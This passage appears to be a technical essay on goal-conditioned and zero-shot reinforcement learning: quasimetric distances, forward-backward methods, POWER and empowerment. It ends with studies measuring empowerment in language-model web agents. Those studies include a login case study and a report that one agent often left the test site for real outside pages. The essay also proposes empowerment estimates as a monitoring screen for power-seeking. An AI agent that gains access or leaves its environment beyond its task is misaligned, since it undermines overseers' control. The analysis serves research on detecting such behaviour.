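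A network that has learned d for every pair of states therefore contains a ranking of states by how many goals can be reached from them. Extracting the ranking doesn't require giving the agent a goal, but it does require a prior over goals, p(g). With the earlier prior that makes room A the goal half the time, K is 0.54 at L and 0.36 at R. The calculation also has to average γᵈ rather than d, because the average distance is infinite at both L and R.

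The ranking depends on the distance differing by direction. With a symmetric distance, an agent at R would appear able to go back to S and reach A in three steps. K would then be 0.84 at R, 0.81 at S and 0.79 at L, so entering the wrong branch would seem almost harmless.

### Pushing states apart

Wang and colleagues' method, quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL), uses a network whose structure guarantees the triangle inequality. When every step costs 1, training maximises

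E[ d(s, g) ], subject to d(s, s′) ≤ 1 for every observed step from s to s′.

Wang and colleagues compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains, where the shortest chain determines how far apart they can get. On the map, the steps from S to L and from L to A can each be at most 1 long. By the triangle inequality, the distance from S to A can then be at most 2, and training pushes it up to that limit. No step leads from R back towards S, so nothing limits the distance from R to S. In practice, QRL gives less weight to distances that are already large, because training otherwise converges slowly.

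One test of QRL used MountainCar, in which a car has to get up a hill and its momentum makes many moves hard to reverse. The test divided position and velocity into a 160 by 160 grid of states, used data from random driving, and scored each method on reaching nine different states. A planner with full knowledge of the world scores 100.

| Method | Score, average of five training runs |
|---|---|
| QRL | 85.6 |
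| QRL's objective with a symmetric distance | 73.3 |
| Q-learning with hindsight relabelling | 22.1 |
| The same, with a quasimetric network | 85.5 |
| Contrastive reinforcement learning | 53.8 |

Q-learning, a standard method that builds up value estimates one step at a time, did as well as QRL once it had a quasimetric network. The objective that pushes states apart therefore added little to the score in this small world. It mattered more for a simulated robot arm, where QRL learned to push an object with about a fifth of the experience that contrastive reinforcement learning needed, while value learning with a quasimetric network did badly. In three mazes with fixed datasets, QRL averaged 163 on randomly chosen goals and contrastive reinforcement learning averaged 151, on a scale where a hand-written controller scores about 100.

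QRL assumes that moves are deterministic. Suppose R is again a trapdoor that opens at random into one of four rooms. The data will contain single steps from R to all four, so QRL will learn a distance of 1 to each, as if the agent could choose where it lands. The same error occurs with hindsight relabelling. K will still be 0.60, but the agent's true average is 0.15, half of what it can achieve from L.

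### Learning which states follow which

Contrastive reinforcement learning, the method that explored widely with a single goal, takes account of chance. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, explain why it works. For each state and action in its memory, the agent takes one state that it reached later in the same attempt and one drawn at random from all its experience. A classifier learns to tell the two apart. With perfect training its score is

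f(s, a, g) = log( p(g | s, a) / p(g) ),

where p(g | s, a) is the discounted share of time that the agent later spent in g, and p(g) is the average of that share over all the data.

The term p(g) is the same for every action, so the action with the highest score is the one that most often led to g. The classifier therefore acts as a goal-conditioned value function, although training uses no reward or distance chosen by a designer. Eysenbach and colleagues report higher success rates than earlier non-contrastive methods on a range of goal-reaching tasks, including some with camera images.

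For the trapdoor, the classifier learns that each room follows a quarter of the time, which gives the correct K of 0.15. But the classifier's scores describe how the agent behaved while collecting the data, with its attempts at different goals pooled. Suppose the agent moved at random on the original map, reaching two rooms half the time each from L and four rooms a quarter of the time each from R. K calculated from these frequencies is 0.15 at both L and R.

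The shares of time that a single policy spends in different states always add up to 1, so having more rooms in reach only divides the same total among more states. More data therefore wouldn't distinguish L from R. R ranks above L only if the calculation allows a different behaviour for each goal.

Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, define a distance that allows this and also takes account of chance. Their successor distance is

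d(s, g) = min log( p(g | g) / p(g | s) ), over all policies,

where p(g | s) is the discounted share of time in g for an agent that starts from s. They prove that it obeys the triangle inequality even when moves have random results. If the results are certain and the agent can stay at g, then p(g | g) is 1 and p(g | s) is γ^H, where H is the number of steps. The successor distance is then H multiplied by a constant.

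To learn it, they use contrastive metric distillation (CMD), which replaces the usual classifier with one built around a quasimetric network. They first tested CMD on a flat surface with four sets of one-way paths, where getting from start to goal could mean combining pieces of different paths. It reached about 80 per cent of goals, compared with about 50 per cent for the best earlier method. They then used six datasets from AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze. The one-step version of CMD succeeded 81 per cent of the time on average, compared with 69 per cent for QRL and 67 per cent for contrastive reinforcement learning. All the networks in that comparison were small, so the gap may not hold for larger ones.

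### Combining frequencies with best routes

The definition of the successor distance uses the best policy for each goal, but CMD's classifier learns from whatever the agent did. In *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025) add two conditions to recover the best-policy distance from such data. Their method, temporal metric distillation (TMD), treats each pair of a state and an action as a separate point with its own distances. The first condition sets the distance from a state to any of its state-action pairs to zero, because the agent can choose any action. The second makes the distance from a state-action pair to a goal consistent with the distances to that goal from the states to which the action may lead.

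Suppose the data again come from random moves on the map. From R, choosing the action for room C adds nothing to the distance, and that action always leads to C in one step. By the triangle inequality, C is at most one step from R, even though the agent went there only a quarter of the time in the data. If R is a trapdoor, no action leads to C more than a quarter of the time, so the distance stays large. The table gives the value of K each method would produce from such data with perfect training.

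| Method | K at L | K at R | K at R if R is a trapdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| QRL | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Contrastive reinforcement learning | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| TMD | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

Myers and colleagues prove that TMD's conditions lead to the optimal distance if the data cover every state and action. In practice, training only penalises violations of the conditions, and the designer sets the size of the penalty based on how much randomness and recombining of routes they expect.

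TMD had a higher success rate than six other methods on 10 of 16 datasets from OGBench, a benchmark for learning to reach goals from fixed data. Each dataset has five test goals, and the results are averages over six training runs. The table shows some of these success rates, in per cent. "Pieces" marks data from which the agent must combine parts of different attempts. The mazes with teleporters have random outcomes.

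| Dataset | TMD | CMD | Contrastive | QRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, medium maze, pieces | 68.5 | 64.8 | 36.2 | 18.0 |
| Ant, large maze, pieces | 37.3 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 18.4 |
| Ant, teleporters, exploratory data | 49.6 | 0.2 | 19.5 | 2.3 |
| Point mass, teleporters, pieces | 29.3 | 15.7 | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| Ant, giant maze, pieces | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Given how QRL treats the trapdoor, its low scores with teleporters are expected. But a method doesn't need a quasimetric to cope with chance, since goal-conditioned implicit value learning reached 44.4 per cent with the point mass without one. All the methods nearly always failed in the giant maze.

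A newer method, ReQRL, improves on QRL's single-step information by estimating where the agent can get in a short sequence of actions. It uses these estimates to limit how fast the learned distance may change in each direction, with a separate condition at walls and other boundaries. Yamada, Pence and Singh (2026), in *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability*, give the example of a vehicle that can turn and drive but can't slide sideways. It can still end up to one side of where it started by turning, driving forward, turning back and reversing. In their simplified model, these four moves, each lasting t, shift it by t². They report that ReQRL mostly outperforms QRL on OGBench and matches or exceeds recent methods on many tasks. Like QRL, ReQRL assumes a world without chance.

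### Hitting times and doorways

K and empowerment give the same ranking on the map, and *The Geometry of Empowerment* links empowerment more generally to how quickly an agent can reach future states. Ji and colleagues consider an agent that makes repeated rollouts from the same state s. In each rollout, the agent follows a skill and stops with probability 1 − γ at every step. They count the rollouts until one stops in a particular future state s₊.

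If the agent picks a new skill at random for every rollout, the expected number is 1/p(s₊ | s). If it always uses skill z, the number is 1/p(s₊ | s, z). Mutual information is the average logarithm of the ratio between these two probabilities, so

I(Z; S₊ | S₀ = s) = E[ log N(s₊) − log N(s₊ | z) ],

where N is the expected number of rollouts, and the average runs over skills and the states in which they stop. Potential empowerment, the maximum over sets of skills, therefore measures how much committing to a skill can reduce the expected number of rollouts, on a logarithmic scale.

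Suppose an agent at R has one skill for each of the four rooms, and count only rollouts that end in a room. The agent needs four rollouts on average to reach a given room with random skills, and one with the right skill. The reduction is log₂ 4 − log₂ 1 = 2 bits. At L, the average falls from two rollouts to one, a reduction of 1 bit. If R is a trapdoor, the agent needs four rollouts whichever skill it uses, so its empowerment is zero. Rollouts that stop before the agent leaves R carry no information about the skill, and including them reduces the 2 bits to 2γ, or 1.8 bits for γ = 0.9.

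The result is stated in rollouts, so it doesn't directly give the number of steps the agent saves. Ji and colleagues prove a second result using the successor distance, in which the agent picks each new skill wherever it has stopped instead of first returning to s. The information that the first skill carries about later states equals the average amount by which committing to that skill reduces the successor distance. This result also holds in continuous worlds, where an agent has no chance of hitting an exact point. The information measured here differs slightly from potential empowerment, although both were high at the same openings on two small grids.

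Those grids had 8 by 8 cells and a wall with one opening, in the middle or in a corner. With γ = 0.95, potential empowerment was highest at the opening in both grids. An agent that keeps changing skills in a doorway will often end up in the wrong half, so committing to one side saves many rollouts. With γ = 0.5, rollouts are too short for the agent to get far. The opening in the middle still scored high, but in the other grid the highest scores moved from the corner to the centre of each half.

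Ji and colleagues title their result "Bottleneck states are high potential empowerment states", which is stronger than what they prove. The equation applies to all states alike, so the evidence about doorways comes from the grids. On the six-room map, L is a bottleneck because it is the only way to A and B, but it has half the empowerment of R. A doorway has high empowerment when it gives the agent quick access to many different places.

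### What would use the ranking

QRL, CMD and TMD train their policies to choose the action that most reduces the distance to the current goal. Policy training averages over many goals, but the policy receives the goal as an input and can choose a different action for each one. It therefore does not need K, and the same is true of any agent that knows its goal.

The planners that Wang and colleagues combined with QRL also use its distances to help an agent reach a goal it already has. One of them, MPPI, simulates many sequences of actions and favours the best. With QRL's values, its average score on randomly chosen maze goals rose from 22 to 61. Wang and colleagues also suggest using the distances to guide A*, a classic search algorithm, towards a given goal.

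A designer could use the ranking to train a policy that receives no goal, by maximising K of the next state. The policy will then enter R every time, or wait at S if it can, like the agent that learns its goal one step later. The ranking could also help with anticipatory planning. The robots at George Mason University needed a separate network to predict the cost of their next task, but if tasks are goals, the average distance from the present end state to the possible next goals would provide that prediction. K could also serve as an extra reward alongside the current goal, similar to the one that Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues proposed for staying able to reach every goal state. A potential-empowerment policy would use the bits from the hitting-time result instead of K. Each of these adds an objective that ordinary goal-conditioned training lacks.

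It is unclear how good the ranking from a trained network would be. Ji and colleagues know of no earlier work that used temporal distances to find central states, and the benchmarks measure only how often agents reach the goals they are given. An agent can do well on them as long as its distances put the available actions in the right order for each goal. Calculating K also requires distances that are comparable between goals and large for goals that are out of reach. The second requirement is difficult to meet because we can't tell from the data that no route exists, only that one does. If a network underestimates the distance from L to the rooms behind R, it will also underestimate what the agent loses by entering L. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a learned distance is short but the agent has never seen a short route, the agent should go and check.

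## Agents trained for every reward function

A goal specifies only where the agent should end up, while a reward function can also penalize crossing the carpet on the way, or lead the agent to settle for the nearer of two chairs. Zero-shot reinforcement learning trains an agent without rewards so that it can later produce a good policy for any reward function it is given, without further learning. If training on many goals makes an agent keep its options open, training for every possible reward function should show the effect most clearly.

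### Turning a reward into a goal

In principle, a single goal can express any reward function. ICLR Blogposts' *Learning to Maximize Rewards via Reaching Goals* gives a construction that adds two states the agent can never leave, one for success and one for failure. At each step, the episode continues as before with probability γ. Otherwise it ends, in success with probability r(s, a) and in failure with probability 1 − r(s, a). The chance of ending in success then equals the discounted return, scaled to an average reward per step, so the policy most likely to reach the success state also maximizes the return.

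Suppose room A on the six-room map gives a reward of 1 per step, room C gives 0.5, and γ is 0.9. In the converted world, an agent that heads for A ends in success 81 per cent of the time, and one that heads for C, 40.5 per cent of the time.

The construction requires rewards between 0 and 1, so the designer may have to rescale them. The new problem also must not discount the goal a second time, because a further discount factor γ′ makes the agent behave as if its discount factor were γγ′, which can change the best policy. The new transition probabilities depend on the reward, so an agent can't practise in the converted world before it knows the reward. The converted problem has only one goal, so the goal prior puts all its probability on that goal.

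The conversion also makes learning harder, because a steady reward becomes a rare random event. In a small grid world with a cliff, ordinary Q-learning soon succeeded every time on the original problem, while four goal-reaching methods struggled to match it on the converted one. Hindsight relabelling didn't help, because the success state isn't one of the original world's states. In a second test, where the agent had to swim up a river, goal-conditioned Q-learning matched or outperformed ordinary Q-learning once the river was long.

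### Successor features

Zero-shot methods instead separate what the agent can learn in advance from what depends on the reward. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) starts from rewards of the form r = φ·w, where φ is a list of features of each step and w says how much each feature is worth. For any policy, the agent can learn the successor features

ψ(s, a) = E[ Σ γᵗ φₜ ], summed over later steps t,

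which are the discounted totals of each feature that it will collect. The value of the policy for a reward with weights w is then ψ·w. If w changes, the agent multiplies by the new weights and has no need to learn ψ again.

This evaluates one policy for many rewards, but each reward may need a different policy. Later versions therefore train one policy for each code z, which takes the action that maximises ψ(s, a, z)·z. Given a reward, the agent finds the code by linear regression of the reward on the features. The skill-learning method VISR works this way.

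The resulting policy is optimal for every reward that is a weighted sum of the features, so the choice of features matters a lot. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, point out that two features are enough to reach any goal on a ring of n states. Two are also enough for the six rooms. The rooms can be placed 60 degrees apart on a circle, in alphabetical order, with each room's two coordinates as its features. Regression then turns a reward at A into one that is highest at A and decreases with distance around the circle, so the agent goes to A. It can reach the other five goals the same way.

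But suppose the reward is 1 in both A and D, which lie opposite each other. Their contributions to the regression cancel, so the code is zero and the agent has no reason to prefer A or D to any other room. Features that work for every reward with one goal can therefore fail completely on a reward that combines two goals.

Accurate descriptions of the state aren't necessarily good features either. Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* that contrastive successor features can recover the true state variables up to a linear transformation, if the skills are diverse and several other assumptions hold. In a maze, those variables would be the agent's coordinates x and y. Touati and colleagues found that successor features built on x and y couldn't solve the maze, because no reward of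 the form ax + by peaks at a goal in the middle.

### The forward–backward method

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, avoid choosing features by learning to predict where each policy will spend its time. Their forward–backward method, FB for short, trains two networks. The forward network F(s, a, z) represents the future of an agent that takes action a in state s and then follows the policy for code z. The backward network B(s′) represents the ways of reaching s′. Training aims for

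F(s, a, z)·B(s′) ρ(s′) = the discounted share of time that the agent will spend in s′,

where ρ(s′) is how often s′ occurs in the training data. (The original version of B also takes an action as input, and it uses total discounted time in place of the share.) Three definitions complete the method:

- The policy for code z takes the action that maximises F(s, a, z)·z.
- The code for a reward r is the average of r(s′)B(s′) over the data.
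- The value of action a is F(s, a, z)·z, expressed as an average reward per step.

The proof that this gives optimal policies is short. The value of a policy is the sum, over states, of its share of time in each state multiplied by the reward there. Each share can be replaced with F·B ρ. F doesn't depend on s′, so it comes out of the sum, leaving the average of rB, which is the code z. The value is therefore F·z. The policy for z always picks the action with the highest F·z, so no other action is better according to the policy's own values, and any policy for which this holds is optimal.

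On the six-room map, suppose that only the final rooms carry rewards and that each makes up a sixth of the data. In a simple exact solution, B has six coordinates, one per room, and each room is represented by a 1 in its own coordinate and 0 in the others. If A gives a reward of 6 per step and C gives 3, the code is (1, 0, 0.5, 0, 0, 0). With γ = 0.9, an agent at S that goes straight to a room spends 0.81 of its discounted time there, and dividing by the room's share of the data, ρ = 1/6, gives 4.86.

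| First move | Room the policy then enters | F(S, move, z) | F·z |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | A | (4.86, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 4.86 |
| R | C | (0, 0, 4.86, 0, 0, 0) | 2.43 |

The agent moves to L. If A instead gives a reward of −6 per step, the code becomes (−1, 0, 0.5, 0, 0, 0). The best room that L leads to is then B, which gives no reward, so without any further learning the agent moves to R and enters C.

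Training relies on a consistency condition. The share of time that the agent will spend in s′ equals 1 − γ if it is there now, or 0 if not, plus γ times the share it will spend there from its next state. The agent can check this condition on any recorded step, whatever it was trying to do, so it can learn from old data without seeing a reward.

Touati and Ollivier tested FB on two mazes, a simulated robot arm and the video game Ms. Pac-Man. With enough dimensions, it reached goals about as well as goal-conditioned Q-learning over three training runs. It also performed tasks that the goal-conditioned agent couldn't be given, such as reaching a target while avoiding forbidden places. The code for this task is B(target) minus a multiple of B(place) for each forbidden place.

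### Where "every reward" stops

The theorem covers every bounded reward function if F and B are exact. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that exact F and B in a finite world need at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. The six-room map has 14 such pairs, counting one action in each final room. Six dimensions were enough above only because the rewards depended on the final room alone. A continuous world has infinitely many pairs, so no finite network can represent F and B exactly.

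With fewer dimensions, some rewards produce arbitrarily large errors. Suppose B uses the two circular coordinates, and A and D each give a reward of 1,000 per step. The code and the predicted value are then both zero, although the best policy earns an average of 810. Touati and Ollivier acknowledge that their method treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero. They expect it to capture broad differences between regions first and to blur local detail. In one maze, an agent with 25 dimensions often stopped next to its goal.

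A second limit comes from the data. If the agent never visited A while collecting data, the average doesn't include the reward at A, and the agent will ignore A however large that reward is. FB doesn't solve exploration, and *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) notes that nobody had properly analysed how to explore for FB.

The third limit is the distribution of codes in training. Touati and Ollivier draw z from a bell curve in every dimension. With perfect training this would make no difference, because the network would learn the best policy for every code. A real network has limited capacity and performs best on the kinds of codes that are most common in training, so the distribution of z acts as a prior over rewards. In the six-dimensional example, a random code corresponds to independent random rewards in all six rooms. Fewer than 2 per cent of such codes point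 within 25 degrees of the code for a single goal. If the designer knows something about the rewards to expect, Touati and Ollivier suggest drawing codes that match them.

### Which rewards the objective serves

*Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) makes the prior over rewards explicit by defining the objective as the average return over a known distribution of rewards. The agent converts each reward drawn from that distribution into a code and runs the policy for that code. A code of limited size has to stand for many different rewards. Ollivier proves that the best policy for a code is the optimal policy for the average of all the rewards that share it.

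Under a white-noise prior, each state's reward is an independent draw from a bell curve. The average reward for code z is then z·φ, the reward that successor-feature agents already train on, so for given features their training is the right one under this prior. Ollivier also considers priors in which rewards vary smoothly between neighbouring states, or are placed on one or a few random goals.

He also found, unexpectedly, that the skill-learning method VISR maximises the average return under white-noise rewards, apart from how it scales the codes and features. VISR's objective is a bound on mutual information, so training with it raises both a measure of effective empowerment and a measure of readiness for random rewards.

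Training for a very broad prior can still produce very narrow features. Ollivier analyses an agent that can reach any state and stay there, but is limited to one feature. Under any bell-curve prior, including the smooth ones, the best single feature depends on the reward in only two states, and the agent goes to whichever has the higher reward. From S on the six-room map, the agent would compare only two of the rooms. With white noise, it would get 45 per cent of the reward that an agent comparing all six could get.

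If the rewards are always single goals, one feature can be enough, because it only has to give each goal a different number. But Ollivier notes that zero-shot methods are unnecessary in that case, since ordinary goal-conditioned training works. He recommends mixing priors, though he says it's unclear how far this would prevent narrow features.

### Scores from 2022 to 2026

The first systematic test, by Touati and colleagues in 2022, compared FB with ten kinds of successor features. The agents first learned from a fixed dataset without rewards, then received 13 tasks, such as making a simulated robot walk, flip or run backwards. For most tasks, they computed the code from 10,000 samples of the reward. FB reached 81 per cent of the score of TD3, a standard algorithm trained separately on each task using the same data with rewards. Successor features based on how states connect came second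 with 74 per cent. All the test worlds were deterministic.

Researchers now call such agents behavioural foundation models. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) lists FB-CPR among them. Tirinzoni and colleagues built this method on FB and used it to train Meta Motivo, which controls a simulated humanoid. BFM-Zero is another model for humanoids. According to *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026), the approach also works on humanoid robots, where the agent has to control many joints and handle frequent contact with the ground. Getting a humanoid to follow many commands shows that the method works for complex bodies, but not that it covers every reward.

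TD-JEPA, a recent alternative, predicts a learned summary of the future instead of the share of time the agent will spend in each state. A simpler approach predicts only a summary of the next state. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) reports that this prediction alone fails because the summaries of different states become too alike. Adding a penalty that keeps the summaries distinct makes the approach competitive with more complex methods.

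Zheng and colleagues suspected that FB has trouble converging because F and the policy depend on each other. They trained it in a world with three states, where they could calculate the right answer. After 100,000 updates, its predictions of future states were still off by 0.04 on their measure. They leave open whether FB can converge in general.

Their alternative, one-step FB, predicts the future of whatever policy collected the data. That policy doesn't change, so the circularity disappears, and in the three-state world every error fell to a ten-millionth or less. When given a reward function, the agent picks the action that would be best if it then went back to the policy that collected the data. This is only one step of improvement, so the resulting policy can fall short where several are needed.

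The table gives some of their benchmark scores, averaged over eight training runs. Only scores in the same row are comparable. HILP and ICVF learn distances to goals.

| Tasks | FB | One-step FB | TD-JEPA | HILP | ICVF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 400 | 379 | 316 | 393 | 619 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 185 | 116 | 187 |
| Four-legged robot | 246 | 645 | 461 | 352 | 546 |
| Jaco robot arm | 10 | 22 | 13 | 20 | 23 |
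| Ant, large maze | 25 | 30 | 14 | 34 | 23 |
| Ant, maze with teleporters | 16 | 11 | 4 | 19 | 29 |
| Moving a single cube | 2 | 3 | 8 | 30 | 13 |

Across all ten groups of tasks Zheng and colleagues tested, one-step FB scored 1.4 times as much as FB on average, or about 1.2 times without the four-legged robot and the Jaco arm. They wrote all the methods from scratch and shared settings between them where possible, because earlier papers had reported inconsistent results on the same benchmarks. This makes the comparison fairer, but a method may do better with settings tuned for it.

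No method scores best on every row. On the last three, where the tasks are to reach goals, methods that learn distances to goals score best. Zheng and colleagues suggest that one-step FB does poorly there because a single goal reduces the reward to the backward representation of one state. Training for all rewards evidently hurts performance when the task is to reach a goal.

### One code at a time

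An agent trained for every reward function doesn't try to keep its options open when it acts. It computes its code before acting, then follows the optimal policy for one reward. In the example with A and C, it enters L without regard to the four rooms it gives up. Ollivier makes the same point about uncertainty. If the agent can reach the state where the average reward for its code is highest, it goes straight there and stays.

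One of an FB agent's many policies does seek control. POWER, the normalised average of the best attainable value over many rewards, assigns a number to each state, so it can serve as a reward function. Given the code for that reward, an exact FB agent would wait at S if it could, and otherwise enter R. But training doesn't favour this code over others, and the agent follows it only if someone supplies it.

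The result changes if the agent must act before it knows its reward. Suppose the goal is A with probability 0.4, C with probability 0.3 and D with probability 0.3, and the agent learns which just after its first move. A natural shortcut is to average the three codes, weighted by their probabilities. Because codes are linear in the reward, this gives the code for the average reward, which is highest in A. The agent therefore enters L and succeeds 40 per cent of the time, although it would succeed 60 per cent of the time if it entered R.

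The shortcut averages the rewards first and then picks one policy for all of them. A better controller would find the best value for each code and then average the values. With γ = 0.9, this gives 0.36 for L and 0.54 for R, so the controller enters R. It needs no further training, because F already contains the values for every code.

With a broad prior in place of three goals, the same calculation gives POWER. If F and B are exact, the highest F(s, a, z)·z over actions is 1 − γ times the optimal value of s. Putting this into the definition of POWER gives

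POWER(s) = (1/γ) · E[ max F(s, a, z)·z − (1 − γ) r(s) ],

where the maximum is over actions and the average runs over rewards r and their codes z. If rewards average zero in every state, the second term vanishes. A designer could then estimate the POWER of any state by drawing a few thousand codes and averaging.

The formula requires accurate values, but an agent can behave well without them. The table shows the formula's results on the six-room map when the rewards in the final rooms are white noise with a variance of 1. The one-step agent has data from random moves. The one-feature agent compares A with B, which from S is as good as comparing any other two rooms.

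| State | Exact FB | One-step FB | One feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1.14 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| R | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0 |
| L | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Any final room | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One-step FB ranks S below both branches because its values are computed as if the agent will return to moving at random after its first move. A controller that acted on this estimate would leave S even if it could wait there for its reward. Yet the same agent reaches every single goal from S perfectly, because its values still put the actions in the right order. The one-feature agent ranks L above R because none of the rooms behind R are useful to it.

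These figures are calculations for perfectly trained agents in a toy world. As with learned distances, a high benchmark score doesn't show that an agent's values would rank states correctly. One could check this by running a separately trained agent from each of several states, for many random rewards, and comparing its average return with the estimate.

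## What has been measured in trained agents

An experiment can show that an agent is able to control its surroundings, that agents with more control succeed more often, or that an agent prefers to have control even when its goal doesn't require it. Only the third finding would be evidence of a drive for control. SEE's agents have this preference, but they learned it from a separate reward for potential empowerment. The most detailed measurements in other systems are of agents' ability to control their surroundings.

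### Estimating empowerment from text

Song and colleagues measure the effective empowerment of language-model agents, which act by writing commands or by clicking on web pages. They average

I(A; S₊ | S = s)

over the states s that the agent encounters, where A is its next action and S₊ is its state a random number of steps later. The action takes the place of the skill code.

Counting how often each action leads to each state doesn't work well with text, because two differently worded observations can describe the same state. Their method, EELMA, avoids counting:

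1. The agent attempts many tasks, and the researchers record its observations and actions.
2. A pretrained text model turns each observation and action into a short list of numbers.
3. One classifier learns to pick the true later observation out of a set of decoys, given the present observation and action. Another learns to do so from the present observation alone.
4. The difference between their scores estimates log( p(o₊ | o, a) / p(o₊ | o) ), which is how much the action adds to the prediction of a later observation o₊. The average difference is the estimate of empowerment.

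The agent's goal is in its prompt, but the calculation uses neither goals nor rewards. Each classifier's objective gives a lower bound on mutual information, but the estimate is the difference between two such bounds, so it can be too high or too low. Some estimates are negative, although mutual information can't be negative.

Song and colleagues tested EELMA on two text games in which they could also calculate empowerment directly: a small grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Across states, the rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the directly calculated values was 0.80 to 0.94. In the grid, empowerment was very low when fixed boxes enclosed the agent, higher when there was a way out, and higher still when the agent could move the boxes.

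When a language model reworded the observations, direct counting was typically off by 0.30 bits on the grid and 0.44 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, compared with 0.05 and 0.13 bits for EELMA. But in an appendix, EELMA's average for the reworded Tower of Hanoi is 0.025 bits, far below the true average of 0.295.

In the games, the empowerment score varied with the agents' ability. When the agents could no longer reason step by step before acting, their empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, and they earned less reward. Empowerment and reward both rose when the agents could remember more of their previous steps. Song and colleagues also calculated the maximum possible empowerment, and found that agents achieved a smaller share of it as the number of boxes or disks grew. Larger Qwen2.5 models had more empowerment than smaller ones, but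 Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 showed no clear trend with size.

### Empowerment and success on realistic tasks

Song and colleagues expected agents with more empowerment to perform better across many tasks, based on a theorem that links empowerment to average reward. They tested this on WebArena, a benchmark with working copies of several kinds of website, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B. On the GitLab, Reddit and shop-administration tasks, the rank correlation between empowerment and discounted reward was between 0.83 and 0.94. On the shopping tasks there was no clear relationship, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than finding the right page.

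Across all 16 combinations of model and website, the correlation was only 0.39. With 16 independent points, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in seven. Simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, had correlations of at most 0.16.

The Reddit results show how the ranking can go wrong.

| Model | Success rate | Discounted reward | Estimated empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
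| GPT-4o | 14.2% | 0.054 | 0.71 bits |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.7% | 0.015 | 0.42 bits |
| o3 | 17.1% | 0.032 | 0.39 bits |

The o3 agent completed the most tasks but had the least empowerment of the three. It often took more steps, which lowered its discounted reward, but that reward was still twice GPT-4o-mini's. Qwen did poorly but had about as much empowerment as GPT-4o-mini and o3, because in 40 per cent of its attempts it left the test site for outside pages such as the real Reddit. It could control where it went, but this didn't help with the task.

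Song and colleagues found a similar problem on τ-bench, where agents handle customer-service requests. On airline tasks, empowerment rose with model size from 0.59 to 0.74 bits, as did reward. On retail tasks, where the models passed only 3 to 7 per cent, the smaller models scored higher on empowerment. They made up many invalid commands, each of which produced its own error message, and EELMA counted the variety of messages as control.

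All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and they failed most of the web tasks. The correlation could well be different for the much more capable agents of 2026.

The score also can't show whether an agent prefers to keep its options open. Suppose we apply the same definition to the six-room map, counting only the final room as the outcome. If the agent knows its uniformly drawn goal from the start, its first move carries 0.92 bits and its second carries 1.67 bits on average, for a mean of 1.29 bits. If the agent instead learns its goal only after the first move, always enters R, and then goes to each of the four rooms there equally often, its first move carries no information because it never varies, and its second carries 2 bits, for a mean of 1 bit. The agent that keeps its options open therefore gets the lower score. An agent that always goes to the same room scores zero, even if that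 room is always its goal.

### Logging in

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes this line of work as measuring the power of language-model agents, using "power" to mean influence over future states. Song and colleagues make the connection to power themselves in a case study of logging in. They changed the shop-administration site so that the agent had to find a username and password on another page and enter them before it could do its task.

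GPT-4o with a memory of one step logged in on 137 of 182 tasks. GPT-4o-mini never logged in, and neither did GPT-4o without a memory, although it had only 20 attempts. Typing valid login details had an average empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 bits for invalid ones. The difference was clear for passwords but not for usernames, which had few invalid entries to compare.

EELMA therefore detected an important gain in access although no one had specified that logging in mattered. This could make it useful for monitoring. But every task required the agent to log in, and the prompt template in the appendix gives the address of the page with the passwords. The case study shows that the agent could gain access, but it provides no evidence that the agent sought more than its task required. Song and colleagues also say that high empowerment does not necessarily mean that an agent seeks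 power, and they suggest using their estimates for preliminary screening.

### Pre-training on empowerment

An agent that already seeks control may learn new goals faster. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, tested this in a gridworld. They trained agents to maximise empowerment, then continued training the same policy with a reward for reaching a goal instead.

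The choice of horizon matters here. In 32 steps an agent can reach most of the grid from almost anywhere, so 32-step empowerment hardly distinguishes one cell from another. Schneider and colleagues therefore add up empowerment over many horizons,

E_λ(s) = Σ λᵏ Eₖ₊₁(s), summed from k = 0 to the episode length,

with λ = 0.95, so that shorter horizons count for more.

Schneider and colleagues fine-tuned agents separately on every possible goal, using REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, and an actor-critic method, which also learns a value function. This took 835 runs per algorithm. Pre-trained agents learned faster than agents that started from scratch, though the gap was smaller for actor-critic. Two other algorithms, PPO and DQN, learned from images, with a new random goal in each episode. Pre-training gave PPO no clear benefit, but it helped DQN learn faster and reach somewhat better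 final performance. Schneider and colleagues show the gains as learning curves and don't give a speed-up factor.

The curves also leave out the pre-training steps. For REINFORCE and actor-critic, pre-training took 16 million steps, as many as the fine-tuning for one goal, so it reduces total training only if the agent can reuse the result for many goals. Schneider and colleagues also calculated the empowerment of each cell in advance, which is feasible only in a small world.

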